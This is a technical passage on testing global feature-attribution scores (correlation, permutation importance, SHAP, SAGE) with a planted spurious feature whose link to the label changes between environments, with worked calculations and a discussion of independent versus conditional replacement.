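# Testing global feature attributions with a spurious feature whose link to the label changes between environments

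## Global attributions, environments and spurious features

A feature attribution scores how much each input matters to a predictive model. It can explain a single prediction, such as one patient's estimated risk, or describe the model's overall behaviour by giving each feature one score for a whole dataset, which is called a global attribution. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) separates individualised from global importance in this way. People who build or audit models read global scores as a list of what the model depends on. One way to check the list is to plant a feature whose link to the label (the quantity to predict) holds in one dataset and fails in another, and see whether the feature's score changes with the link.

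A feature's link to the label sometimes changes in practice. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated a deployment using the records of 147,000 hospital procedures, with 2,185 features each. They trained a model on the first year to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, then ran it unchanged on the next three years. One feature marked atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. This feature lowered the model's error in the training year and early in the deployment, but then became less useful, and by the end it was making the predictions worse. The researchers traced the drift to new technology and staffing, which had changed the duration of atrial fibrillation ablation, a procedure that treats the condition.

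An environment is a data source with its own joint distribution of features and label, such as a hospital, a period or a simulated setting. The first and last years of the hospital records are two environments. A core feature has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration, while a spurious feature's relation to the label changes. An environment is decorrelated if the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and flipped if the feature predicts the label with the opposite sign. A model's reliance on a feature is how far its output changes when someone changes that feature and holds the others fixed. A suppressor, which is a feature unrelated to the label that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature, does not fit neatly into these categories.

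"Spurious" also has an older sense, "not causal". The atrial fibrillation feature is spurious by the definition above, because its relation to the label changed, but probably not in the older sense, since the kind of procedure plausibly affects how long it takes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, discusses both senses and an argument that connects them. The argument is that complex causal systems consist of fairly independent parts, so a change of domain disturbs only a few of them, and links without a direct causal basis are more likely to change. He also argues that no definition of spuriousness is very meaningful without domain knowledge, because in language data nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree. A planted feature avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which relation will change.

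### Three ways a spurious link arises

In the diagrams below, C is a core feature, S is the spurious feature, Y is the label, and each arrow points from a cause to its effect.

```
common cause               C --> Y <-- U --> S
label causes the feature   C --> Y --> S
selection of the sample    C --> Y --> K <-- S
                           (the dataset holds only cases with K = 1)
```

In all three, changing S by hand leaves Y where it was. S predicts Y all the same.

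Eisenstein illustrates the common cause with a toy example of restaurant reviews whose writers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. A simple grammar produces a positive pizza sentence with probability (1+α)/4, a negative sushi sentence with the same probability, and each of the two remaining combinations with probability (1−α)/4. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is therefore (1+α)/2, which is 90% for α = 0.8, 50% for α = 0 (a decorrelated environment) and 10% for α = −0.8 (a flipped one). Swapping "pizza" for "movie" would not change a sentence's sentiment. In this example the common cause affects the label only through the other words, so a model that interprets those words correctly gains no accuracy from "pizza". If the common cause also affects the label by another route, as in the diagram, S adds information that C lacks.

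A label that causes the feature makes S more tempting still. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use this system:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$$

Here $X_1$ causes the label and $X_2$ is an effect of it. A least-squares regression of Y on $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 whatever the value of σ². A regression on both features has coefficients 1/(σ²+1) for the cause and σ²/(σ²+1) for the effect. These are about 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 with σ² = 20. The best predictor within either environment gives $X_2$ a large weight because $X_2$ contains the random part of Y, which $X_1$ does not. An attribution that ranked $X_2$ low in either environment would therefore misdescribe both the data and the model.

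Selection can make S and Y correlated in a dataset even when there is no causal link between them in the world at large. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a set of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, so a network learns the landscape and then fails to recognize a cow on a beach. Suppose that animal and background were independent and evenly split, and that the collection included every picture of a cow on grass or a camel on sand but only one in four of the others. Then 80% of the cow pictures would show grass. If it included only one in nine of the others, 90% would. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine these same two percentages for pictures from two countries.

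Ordinary training cannot distinguish these links from sound ones. It minimises the average error on the training data, which is called empirical risk minimisation. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that this objective does not refer to the spurious attribute. If the attribute correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the sound features, the model will rely on it more.

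### Where two-environment designs come from

The practice of comparing environments to sort features began in causal inference. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) relies on the fact that the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes stays the same when an intervention acts on other variables but not directly on the variable itself. Its method, invariant causal prediction, uses this property to look for the label's direct causes. For each subset of the features, it tests whether a single regression with a single error distribution fits every environment, then returns the features common to all the subsets that pass. The method can limit the probability of returning a feature that is not a direct cause. This guarantee chiefly assumes that no intervention acts directly on the label and, in the main treatment, that no hidden confounder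 influences it.

One of their examples comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of a gene labelled YMR321C varied more when the experimenters intervened on other genes than in the observational data, so the empty subset failed. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene passed. The method depends on differences between environments. If all environments are identical and the data are Gaussian, every subset can pass, including the empty one, and then no feature is common to all of them.

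Invariant causal prediction works on named variables, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted something usable on pixels. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation of the input on top of which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Their practical version minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

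where $R^e$ is the error in environment e, Φ the whole predictor and λ the weight of the penalty. The number w multiplies the predictor's output. If multiplying by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the error in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty bites. A predictor that uses a feature with 80% reliability in one environment and 90% in another will be overconfident in one of them or underconfident in the other, and so it pays.

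They tested this on Colored MNIST, which they built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They set the colour to match the resulting label, then flipped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment, while the digit agrees with it 75% of the time in all three. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes the same procedure step by step. The order of the steps matters because the colour comes from the noisy label, not from the digit, so the label causes the feature.

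| Training method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training, greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75 | 75 |

The first three rows are averages over ten runs. A model that used only colour would get 10% in the test environment, and ordinary training scores not far above that. The model trained with invariant risk minimisation scores about six points below one trained without colour, though Arjovsky and colleagues noted that it was not perfectly invariant.

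Later work found problems with the method. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to a different coloured MNIST, with two colours per label. It tried four environments with a fixed colour per label in each, and then two environments with the colours mixed 60:40 in one and 40:60 in the other. Neither attempt beat ordinary training, while the greyscale baseline worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles in Colored MNIST, making colour the stable feature and the digit the unstable one, and the practical version's failures were clearest there. The data design has held up better than the algorithm, but a model trained with this procedure cannot be taken as a certified example of one that ignores colour.

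Both lines of work tested learning methods, and the measure on Colored MNIST was accuracy. Accuracy can show that a model fails in a new environment, but not which feature is responsible. In Colored MNIST, the experimenters knew that the feature was color because they had added it themselves.

### The standard global scores

Association scores come from the statistical dependence between a feature and the label, or between a feature and the model's output. The most familiar are squared correlation and mutual information:

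$$\rho_i^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,Y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad I(X_i;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Squared correlation measures the share of the label's variance that a linear function of $X_i$ explains. Mutual information measures how much knowing $X_i$ reduces uncertainty about the label, whether or not the relation is linear. Neither measure has a sign.

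Permutation importance is a loss-based score: it measures how much the model's error grows when shuffling breaks a feature's connection with everything else. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it for any model f. Let $e_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's expected loss on intact cases and $e_{\text{switch}}$ its expected loss when the value of $X_i$ comes from an independently drawn case. The score is

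$$\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad e_{\text{switch}}(f)-e_{\text{orig}}(f)$$

A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that scrambling it makes no difference. The ratio can fall below 1, as in Fisher and colleagues' example of a model that treats a feature as positively correlated with the label when the correlation is negative, so that random values give a lower loss than the real ones. They call the ratio "model reliance", but it differs from reliance in the sense above because it depends on the labels as well as on the model's output.

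The two remaining scores rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Let w(T) be the gain that a set T of players achieves, out of d players in total. Player i receives

$$\phi_i(w)=\frac1d\sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|T|}^{-1}\big[w(T\cup\{i\})-w(T)\big]$$

where D is the set of all players. In words, let the players join one at a time, note how much the gain rises when i joins, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined. Colored MNIST provides a small example. In the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, the best guess from the digit alone beats a coin toss by 25 percentage points and the best guess from colour alone by 40. With both available the figure is still 40, because wherever they disagree colour is the better bet. If colour joins before the digit, colour adds 40 and the digit nothing.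 If the digit joins before colour, the digit adds 25 and colour 15. The averages are 27.5 points for colour and 12.5 for the digit. They sum to 40, as Shapley values must, and the digit receives credit although it improves no guess once colour is available.

A SHAP value applies this rule to one prediction. The players are the features, and the gain from a set T is the model's expected output given the values of the features in T. The global score averages the sizes of these values over the n cases in the dataset:

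$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\phi_i(x^{(j)})\big|$$

A feature's mean absolute attribution measures how far the feature typically moves the model's output, up or down. It is calculated without labels, so it cannot show whether the movement makes predictions more accurate.

SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, divides up the model's predictive performance. Write $f_T(x_T)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_T=x_T]$ for the model with access only to the features in T, and $f_\varnothing$ for its average prediction. The gain is the reduction in loss

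$$v_f(T)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_T(X_T),Y)\big]$$

and the SAGE value of a feature is its Shapley value $\phi_i(v_f)$: its average contribution to lowering the model's loss. If the loss is cross-entropy and the model is optimal, SAGE becomes a weighted average of the mutual information between $X_i$ and the label, given each possible subset of the other features. That ties it to the data as much as to the model.

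Because SAGE values depend on the data as well as the model, two perfectly correlated features always receive equal values, and a feature that the model never uses can get a value above zero if it is correlated with one that the model does use. Covert and colleagues remark that this may be desirable in some cases. In practice, their algorithm fills in missing features from the marginal distribution, ignoring their dependence on the features that are present. This makes the values reflect how the model works more, and the information in each feature less. Two SAGE implementations that fill in missing features differently could therefore give a correlated spurious feature different values, even if neither has a bug.

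### The test

The test generates data for an environment A, where the spurious feature predicts the label, and an environment B, where their correlation is removed or reversed. It then computes the global attribution in each environment and compares the spurious feature's rank among all the features. A score passes if it ranks the feature high in A and low in B.

In a fixed-model test, the experimenter trains one model in environment A and computes its attributions on data from both A and B. In a retrained-model test, the experimenter trains a separate model in each environment. This choice doesn't affect association scores between features and labels, because they are computed without a model.

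In the hospital simulation, which was a fixed-model design, Lundberg and colleagues mimicked a bug in a data pipeline by exchanging the labels of two operating rooms, numbers 6 and 13, once two-thirds of the data had passed. The swap did not visibly change the model's overall error, but the Shapley value of the loss for the room 6 feature changed markedly when the swap began. However, they plotted that feature's score over time, not its rank among the other 2,184 features.

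## What each kind of score should return: a worked example

A case with three binary variables can be solved by hand, and the solution gives a standard for judging runs on real models. The label y, a core feature c and a spurious feature s each take the values −1 and +1 equally often. In every environment, c agrees with y in 75% of cases, and c and s are independent given y. In environment A, s agrees with y in 90% of cases. Environment B has two versions, a decorrelated one where s agrees with y in 50% of cases and a flipped one where it agrees in 10%. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* similarly reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour.

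Most of the results need only three averages. If q is the share of cases in which s agrees with y, then

$$\mathbb{E}[cy]=0.75-0.25=0.5,\qquad \mathbb{E}[sy]=2q-1,\qquad r=\mathbb{E}[cs]=0.5\,(2q-1)$$

The third average is the product of the first two because c and s are independent given y. All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so these averages are also correlations. The correlation r between c and s is 0.4 in A, 0 in the decorrelated B and −0.4 in the flipped B.

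### The best model in environment A

Observing c = +1 multiplies the odds of y = +1 by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and observing s = +1 multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A value of −1 divides the odds by the same factor. The odds start at 1 because the label is balanced. With natural logarithms, the best model in A therefore has the log-odds

$$f(c,s)=c\log 3+s\log 9=\log 3\,(c+2s)$$

When both features are +1, the model gives y = +1 odds of 27 to 1, which is a probability of 27/28, or about 96%. When the features disagree, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the value of s. The model therefore always predicts s, and the core feature affects only its confidence. The model's accuracy is 90% in A, 50% in the decorrelated B and 10% in the flipped B.

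*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* works out a similar model for the two training environments of Colored MNIST. The least-squares predictor returns 0.89 when both bits are +1, and −0.31 when the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1, so its sign follows the colour. In the flipped environment its average loss (half the squared error) is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a model that always returns 0. Some scores can be negative because using the colour in this environment is worse than using no features.

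### Association with the label and with the output

The squared correlation of s with the label is (2q−1)², which is 0.64 in A, 0 in the decorrelated B and 0.64 in the flipped B. For c it is 0.25 in all three. Mutual information follows the same pattern, with s scoring 0.53 bits in A, 0 in the decorrelated B and 0.53 in the flipped B.

For association with the output, take the log-odds of the model trained in A. The factor log 3 cancels in a correlation, which leaves c + 2s. Its variance is 1 + 4 + 4r, its covariance with s is 2 + r and its covariance with c is 1 + 2r. Hence

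$$\mathrm{Corr}(s,f)^2=\frac{(2+r)^2}{5+4r},\qquad \mathrm{Corr}(c,f)^2=\frac{(1+2r)^2}{5+4r}$$

For s, this gives 2.4²/6.6 = 0.87 in A, 4/5 = 0.80 in the decorrelated B and 1.6²/3.4 = 0.75 in the flipped B. For c, it gives 1.8²/6.6 = 0.49, 1/5 = 0.20 and 0.2²/3.4 = 0.01 in the same three environments.

The core feature's score falls almost to zero in the flipped B, although neither its relation to the label nor its weight in the model has changed. In A, c usually has the same sign as s, so it correlates with both its own part of the output and the part that comes from s. In B the two features usually have opposite signs, and the larger contribution of s almost cancels that of c. Someone who looked only at this score might conclude that the model had stopped using c.

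The scores also depend on which model output is used. If the predicted label replaces the log-odds, s gets 1.00 in every environment, because the prediction always equals s. The core feature gets r², which is 0.16, 0 and 0.16 in the three environments.

### Mean absolute SHAP

With independent replacement, which fills in a missing feature without regard to the others, the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model is its weight times its distance from its mean:

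$$\phi_i(x)=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) both give this formula. The model above is linear in its log-odds, and both features have mean 0 and take only the values −1 and +1. The absolute SHAP value is therefore 2 log 3 = 2.20 for s and log 3 = 1.10 for c, in every case and every environment.

These values match the model's reliance exactly. Changing s from −1 to +1 with c fixed moves the log-odds by 4.39, and the same change in c moves them by 2.20. The correlation between c and s plays no part in the calculation. (Conditional SHAP values do depend on that correlation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) ties the choice between the two versions to whether the user wants to explain a model or learn about the process behind the data.)

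### Scores based on the model's loss

For permutation importance, shuffling s makes it independent of y, so a model that always predicts s then has 50% accuracy. The fall in accuracy is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in A, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the decorrelated B and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 in the flipped B. In the ratio form of Fisher and colleagues, with the error rate as the loss, the corresponding values are 5, 1 and 0.56.

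Accuracy misses everything that c does. Shuffling c never changes a decision, so its importance is 0 in all three environments, and in the decorrelated B the core and spurious features tie at 0. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, also registers changes in confidence. With y = +1, the model's loss takes four values:

- 0.04 when c and s are both right
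- 0.29 when only s is right
- 1.39 when only c is right
- 3.33 when both are wrong

These losses, weighted by how often they occur, average 0.28 in A, 0.99 in the decorrelated B and 1.70 in the flipped B. Shuffling s makes the average 0.99 in all three, so the importance of s is 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The same calculation for c gives 0.11, 0.27 and 0.44. The score for c quadruples between A and the flipped B because the model is confidently wrong more often there, and c more often reduces the loss from those mistakes.

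The same problem can hide a spurious feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* has a second example where the stable bit agrees with the label 90% of the time and the unstable one 75% or 80%. The ordinarily trained model's predicted label now depends only on the stable bit, so permutation importance measured in accuracy would be 0 for the unstable bit in every environment. But the unstable bit still affects the model's confidence. When its agreement with the label falls to 10%, the average loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28, while the accuracy doesn't change.

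The practical version of SAGE averages the model's predictions over a missing feature's values. When only s = +1 is given, the model above assigns y = +1 an average probability of 6/7, the mean of 27/28 and 3/4. When only c = +1 is given, the average is 17/28. When neither feature is given, it is 1/2, for a log loss of 0.69.

In the decorrelated B, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.05 if s joins first and from 0.61 to 0.99 if it joins after c. The SAGE value of s is the average of the two reductions in loss, −0.36 and −0.38, which is −0.37. Permutation importance gave 0 here because it compares one uninformative version of s with another. SAGE compares s with its absence, and the loss is lower without s because s makes the predictions more confident but carries no information about the label. The SAGE value is 0.35 in A and −1.08 in the flipped B.

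Covert and colleagues identify when a score based on the model's output equals one based on its loss. If SAGE uses squared error and the model's own output replaces the label, it measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. This value equals the ordinary SAGE value when the model's output is the conditional mean of the label. The model trained in A meets this condition in A, since its probabilities are correct there, but not in either version of B. Two scores can therefore agree in the training environment even though they measure different things.

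Covert and colleagues also ran something close to a fixed-model test on bank marketing records. They increased the month feature by one in a copy of the test data, which lowered the model's accuracy, and the month's SAGE value was much lower than on the intact data. In the operating-room simulation, Lundberg and colleagues swapped the room labels, and the room 6 feature went from reducing the model's loss to increasing it. Both results agree with the signs derived here, although both teams corrupted a feature's coding rather than planting a correlation.

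### Retraining in each environment

In a retrained-model test, the weight of s is log(q/(1−q)), which is 2 log 3 in A, 0 in the decorrelated B and −2 log 3 in the flipped B, while the weight of c remains log 3. The model trained in the decorrelated B predicts c and is right 75% of the time. The model trained in the flipped B predicts the opposite of s and is right 90% of the time, as is the model in A.

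The flipped B is environment A with the two values of s renamed, like exchanging red and green everywhere in an image dataset. A score that doesn't depend on what the values are called must therefore be the same in both environments after retraining. All the scores above have this property, and Covert and colleagues prove a more general version of it for SAGE.

A model trained on equal amounts of data from A and the flipped B gives s no weight as long as the inputs don't reveal which environment a case came from, since s agrees with y in (90% + 10%)/2 = 50% of the pooled cases. If the inputs include a marker e that is +1 in A and −1 in B, the best model has log-odds log 3 (c + 2es). It uses s in every case, reversing its meaning according to e. Mean absolute SHAP splits the credit for the 2es term evenly, giving s and e 1.10 each. The score of s is therefore half of what it was, although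 the model's predictions in A are the same as before.

### What counts as a pass

In the table, "dec." stands for the decorrelated B and "flip" for the flipped B.

| Model | Score | s: A | s: dec. | s: flip | c: A | c: dec. | c: flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Squared correlation with label | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed | Squared correlation with log-odds | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
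| Fixed | Mean absolute SHAP | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Fixed | Permutation importance, accuracy | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | Permutation importance, log loss | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Fixed | SAGE, log loss | 0.35 | −0.37 | −1.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Retrained | Weight in the log-odds | 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Retrained | Squared correlation with log-odds | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
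| Retrained | Mean absolute SHAP | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Retrained | Permutation importance, accuracy | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Every score the table reports for A ranks s above c, so all of them reveal the spurious feature. In B the scores differ from one another, but none of the differences comes from an error in a score.

Scoring features by their unsigned association with the label ranks s lower when its correlation disappears, but gives s the same score whether the correlation is reversed or unchanged. This method would therefore fail a test that used only a flipped environment and pass one that used only a decorrelated environment. Keeping the sign would make the flip visible, but ranking features by absolute value would hide it again.

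For a fixed model, SHAP with independent replacement should keep s at the top in both versions of B, because the model still predicts s. If SHAP ranked s lower with the distribution of s unchanged, the likely cause would be a bug or a badly chosen reference dataset. A score that keeps s at the top is also more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model trained in A is safe to use in B, because s will cause the errors.

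Loss-based scores on a fixed model rank s lower. At least for permutation importance, the sign of the score also distinguishes a link that has disappeared from one that has reversed. The sign isn't enough for SAGE, whose values in the two cases, −0.37 and −1.08, are both negative. Sorting the scores by absolute value would put s back at the top in the flipped B under all three loss-based scores, and the report would look like the one from A.

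Retraining the model on B changes what the test measures. In the decorrelated B, each score should rank s last, because s doesn't predict the label and the new model doesn't use it. In the flipped B, each score should rank s first again, because s is again the best predictor and the new model relies on it as heavily as the original did.

So a claim that a score "passes" is meaningless unless it specifies what the score measures (association with the label, dependence of the output, or effect on the loss), whether the model is fixed or retrained, and whether B is decorrelated or flipped. Testing a fixed model in a flipped B separates the scores most clearly. SHAP should stay at 2.20, permutation importance should turn negative, and the squared correlation with the label should match its value in A.

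All of this assumes that the model learned to use s, which depends partly on how well c predicts the label. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) includes a test in which the correlation between the spurious feature and the label is −0.8 in 400 training examples and about +0.6 in 200 test examples. The reliable feature is present in every positive example and no negative one. The best model in that setting doesn't need the spurious feature, so a correct score of reliance could rank it low even in training. Squared correlation with the label would still give the spurious feature 0.64 in training and 0.36 at test. In the worked example, c is wrong a quarter of the time, which leaves plenty of room for s to improve predictions.

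### Controls

The values in the table are for unlimited data and an ideal model. A real run has neither, so it needs controls to show whether a change in rank comes from the changed link.

One is a pure-noise feature, independent of the label and all other inputs. It shows what "low" means for a score that can't be negative. With 200 cases, for example, the squared correlation between two unrelated variables averages about 0.005. The noise feature also makes the ranking easier to interpret. In a fixed-model test on a decorrelated B, s should fall to the noise feature's level under permutation importance but stay far above it under SHAP. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats a result of Covert and colleagues: if the model's output doesn't depend on a feature, SAGE with marginal replacement gives that feature exactly 0. So if the noise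 feature's score is clearly different from zero, the model learned to depend on it during training, and the attribution is correct.

The noise feature needs to be independent of the other features as well as the label. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) simulates two features that are independent of the label but correlated with each other. The fitted linear model contains the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which roughly cancels on unshuffled data. Shuffling either feature stops the cancellation and increases the error, so permutation importance marks both as relevant. Using either one as the noise feature would have set the floor too high.

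The distribution of each feature should also be the same in A and B, so that only its link to the label changes. If a share π of cases has s = +1, the mean of s is 2π − 1 and its average absolute distance from that mean is 4π(1−π). Raising π from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces this distance from 1 to 0.36, so mean absolute SHAP for s falls from 2.20 to 0.79, below the 1.10 of c. The spurious feature drops from first place to second although the model is the same, and this would happen even if s predicted the label as well as before. Computing the reference mean from A in both environments would keep the score at 2.20.

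Real environments often lack this match. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) models sites that differ by an offset in every spurious feature, such as one from equipment calibration. For non-linear models, changes elsewhere in the data also affect attributions. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares two datasets that differ in how the features determine the label for one group of cases. At the point [0, 0], far from that group, the SHAP value of one feature went from positive to negative. The pattern was much the same for the neural networks and the functions that generated the data, so training noise doesn't explain it.

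A run should also use several random seeds. *RoSHAP* (2026) reports that attribution values and rankings can differ substantially between seeds, train-test splits and fitting procedures, and estimates their distribution by resampling the data. Sampling error alone is large in small test sets. With 200 cases in the decorrelated B, the permutation importance of s, measured in accuracy, has a standard error of about 0.035, so a score of 0.05 would be no evidence that the link survives.

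Some of the variation between seeds reflects real differences between models that fit equally well. If the inputs in the worked example also included an exact copy of s, the model could put its whole weight of 2 log 3 on s, put it all on the copy or split it in any proportion without changing its predictions on intact data. Mean absolute SHAP for s could then be 2.20 with one seed, 1.10 with another (a tie with c) and 0 with a third, and each value would be correct for its model. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the range of a feature's importance over all models whose loss is close to that of a reference model. A fixed-model test that uses only one trained model can't show this range.

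The last control on the list is to test intermediate correlation strengths, which show more than the two endpoints do. As q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the permutation importance of s in a fixed model equals q − 0.5, so it falls linearly and crosses zero at q = 0.5. Squared correlation with the label falls to zero at the same point, then rises again. At q = 0.7 and q = 0.3, permutation importance is 0.2 and −0.2, while squared correlation is 0.16 at both. Mean absolute SHAP stays constant throughout. Three or four intermediate environments would be enough to distinguish these patterns, and a jump in a score between two neighbouring environments would suggest an unstable estimate.

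They also show where the rank changes, which differs between scores:

- For squared correlation with the label, and for mean absolute SHAP with retraining, s drops below c when its agreement with the label falls below 75%.
- For permutation importance in log loss with a fixed model, the threshold is 62.5%.
- For mean absolute SHAP with a fixed model, s never drops below c.

In an environment B with 70% agreement, the ranking would therefore change under the first two scores but not under permutation importance, although permutation importance would fall. The two training environments of Colored MNIST are unsuitable for a test based on ranks, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) evaluated several training methods on Colored MNIST with colour-flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, over ten trials. The predictions of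 its own method stayed stable as the test environment differed more from the training ones, while the other methods did worse. Those rates leave out the middle of the range, including 0.5, where colour and label are uncorrelated and permutation importance should cross zero.

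## What theorems say about confounding and attribution

The SHAP values in the worked example used independent replacement. Conditional replacement instead draws the missing values from cases that match the features still present. Let T be the set of features that are present, $x_T$ their values and $X_{\bar T}$ the missing features. The model's output on T alone is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\big]\ \text{(independent)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\mid X_T=x_T\big]\ \text{(conditional)}$$

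The choice affects a fixed-model test, because the two versions can disagree about whether a model uses the spurious feature at all.

### Independent and conditional replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple example. Two features take the values 0 and 1 equally often and are always equal, and the model returns the first one, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Under conditional replacement, x₂ determines x₁, so adding x₂ first moves the expected output from 1/2 to x₂, and adding it second changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, x₂/2 − 1/4, which is either +1/4 or −1/4. Under independent replacement, it is always 0.

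Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses, even if the two aren't copies of each other. In the worked example, the model retrained in B, where c and s are uncorrelated, has log-odds c log 3 and ignores s. In data from A, the correlation r between c and s is 0.4, so the average of c given s is 0.4s. Adding s before c therefore changes the expected log-odds by 0.4s log 3, while adding it after c changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives s a conditional SHAP value of 0.2s log 3, which has an absolute value of 0.22. The table gives mean absolute SHAP for this model and for the model trained in A.

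| Model | Replacement | s: A | s: dec. | s: flip | c: A | c: dec. | c: flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores s | Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Ignores s | Conditional | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Trained in A | Independent | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trained in A | Conditional | 2.24 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 1.45 | 1.10 | 0.57 |

The second row is awkward for the test because the model never uses s, yet conditional SHAP scores s above a pure-noise feature, which would score 0 throughout, in A and level with it in the decorrelated B. In the last row, s stays first everywhere, but the score of c falls by more than half between A and the flipped B, although c's weight is constant.

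Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement on causal grounds. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers fed into the model, and only the numbers cause the output. Setting some of these inputs by hand leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so the expected output after the intervention is exactly what the independent formula gives. This holds however the real features influence one another. SHAP's original definition was conditional, with independent replacement as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation is the right concept, and that it is a mistake to try to "improve" it by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

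The case for the conditional version is that independent replacement can run the model on inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 in the example with copies. A second model, g = x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂), gives the same output as f on every real case, whatever the number k. Independent replacement gives x₂ no credit in f and a value of size k/2 in g, so the two models get very different explanations because they behave differently on inputs that never occur. Conditional replacement gives both models the same explanation and splits the credit equally between the two features, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome.

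*True to the Model or True to the Data?* draws roughly this distinction, which seems right. An auditor who asks whether a model relies on s needs to replace s independently of the other inputs, since reliance means changing one input and holding the others fixed. If the inputs are nearly copies of each other, though, part of the answer comes from combinations of inputs that don't exist.

### Suppressors

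Independent replacement doesn't settle what to do with a feature that the model uses and that has no relation to the label. Let the label y and a noise variable n be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the features be

$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

The difference x₁ − x₂ equals y, so the best model has weights 1 and −1 and makes no errors. Without x₂, the best model is x₁/2, and its mean squared error is 1/2. So x₂ is a suppressor, because including it removes an error equal to half the label's variance although its correlation with the label is 0.

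The standard scores disagree about it:

- Squared correlation gives x₂ a score of 0, both with the label and with the model's output, because the output equals the label.
- Mean absolute SHAP with independent replacement gives 0.80 to x₂ and 1.13 to x₁.
- Permutation importance in squared error gives 2 to x₂ and 4 to x₁.
- SAGE with conditional replacement and squared error gives 1/4 to x₂ and 3/4 to x₁.

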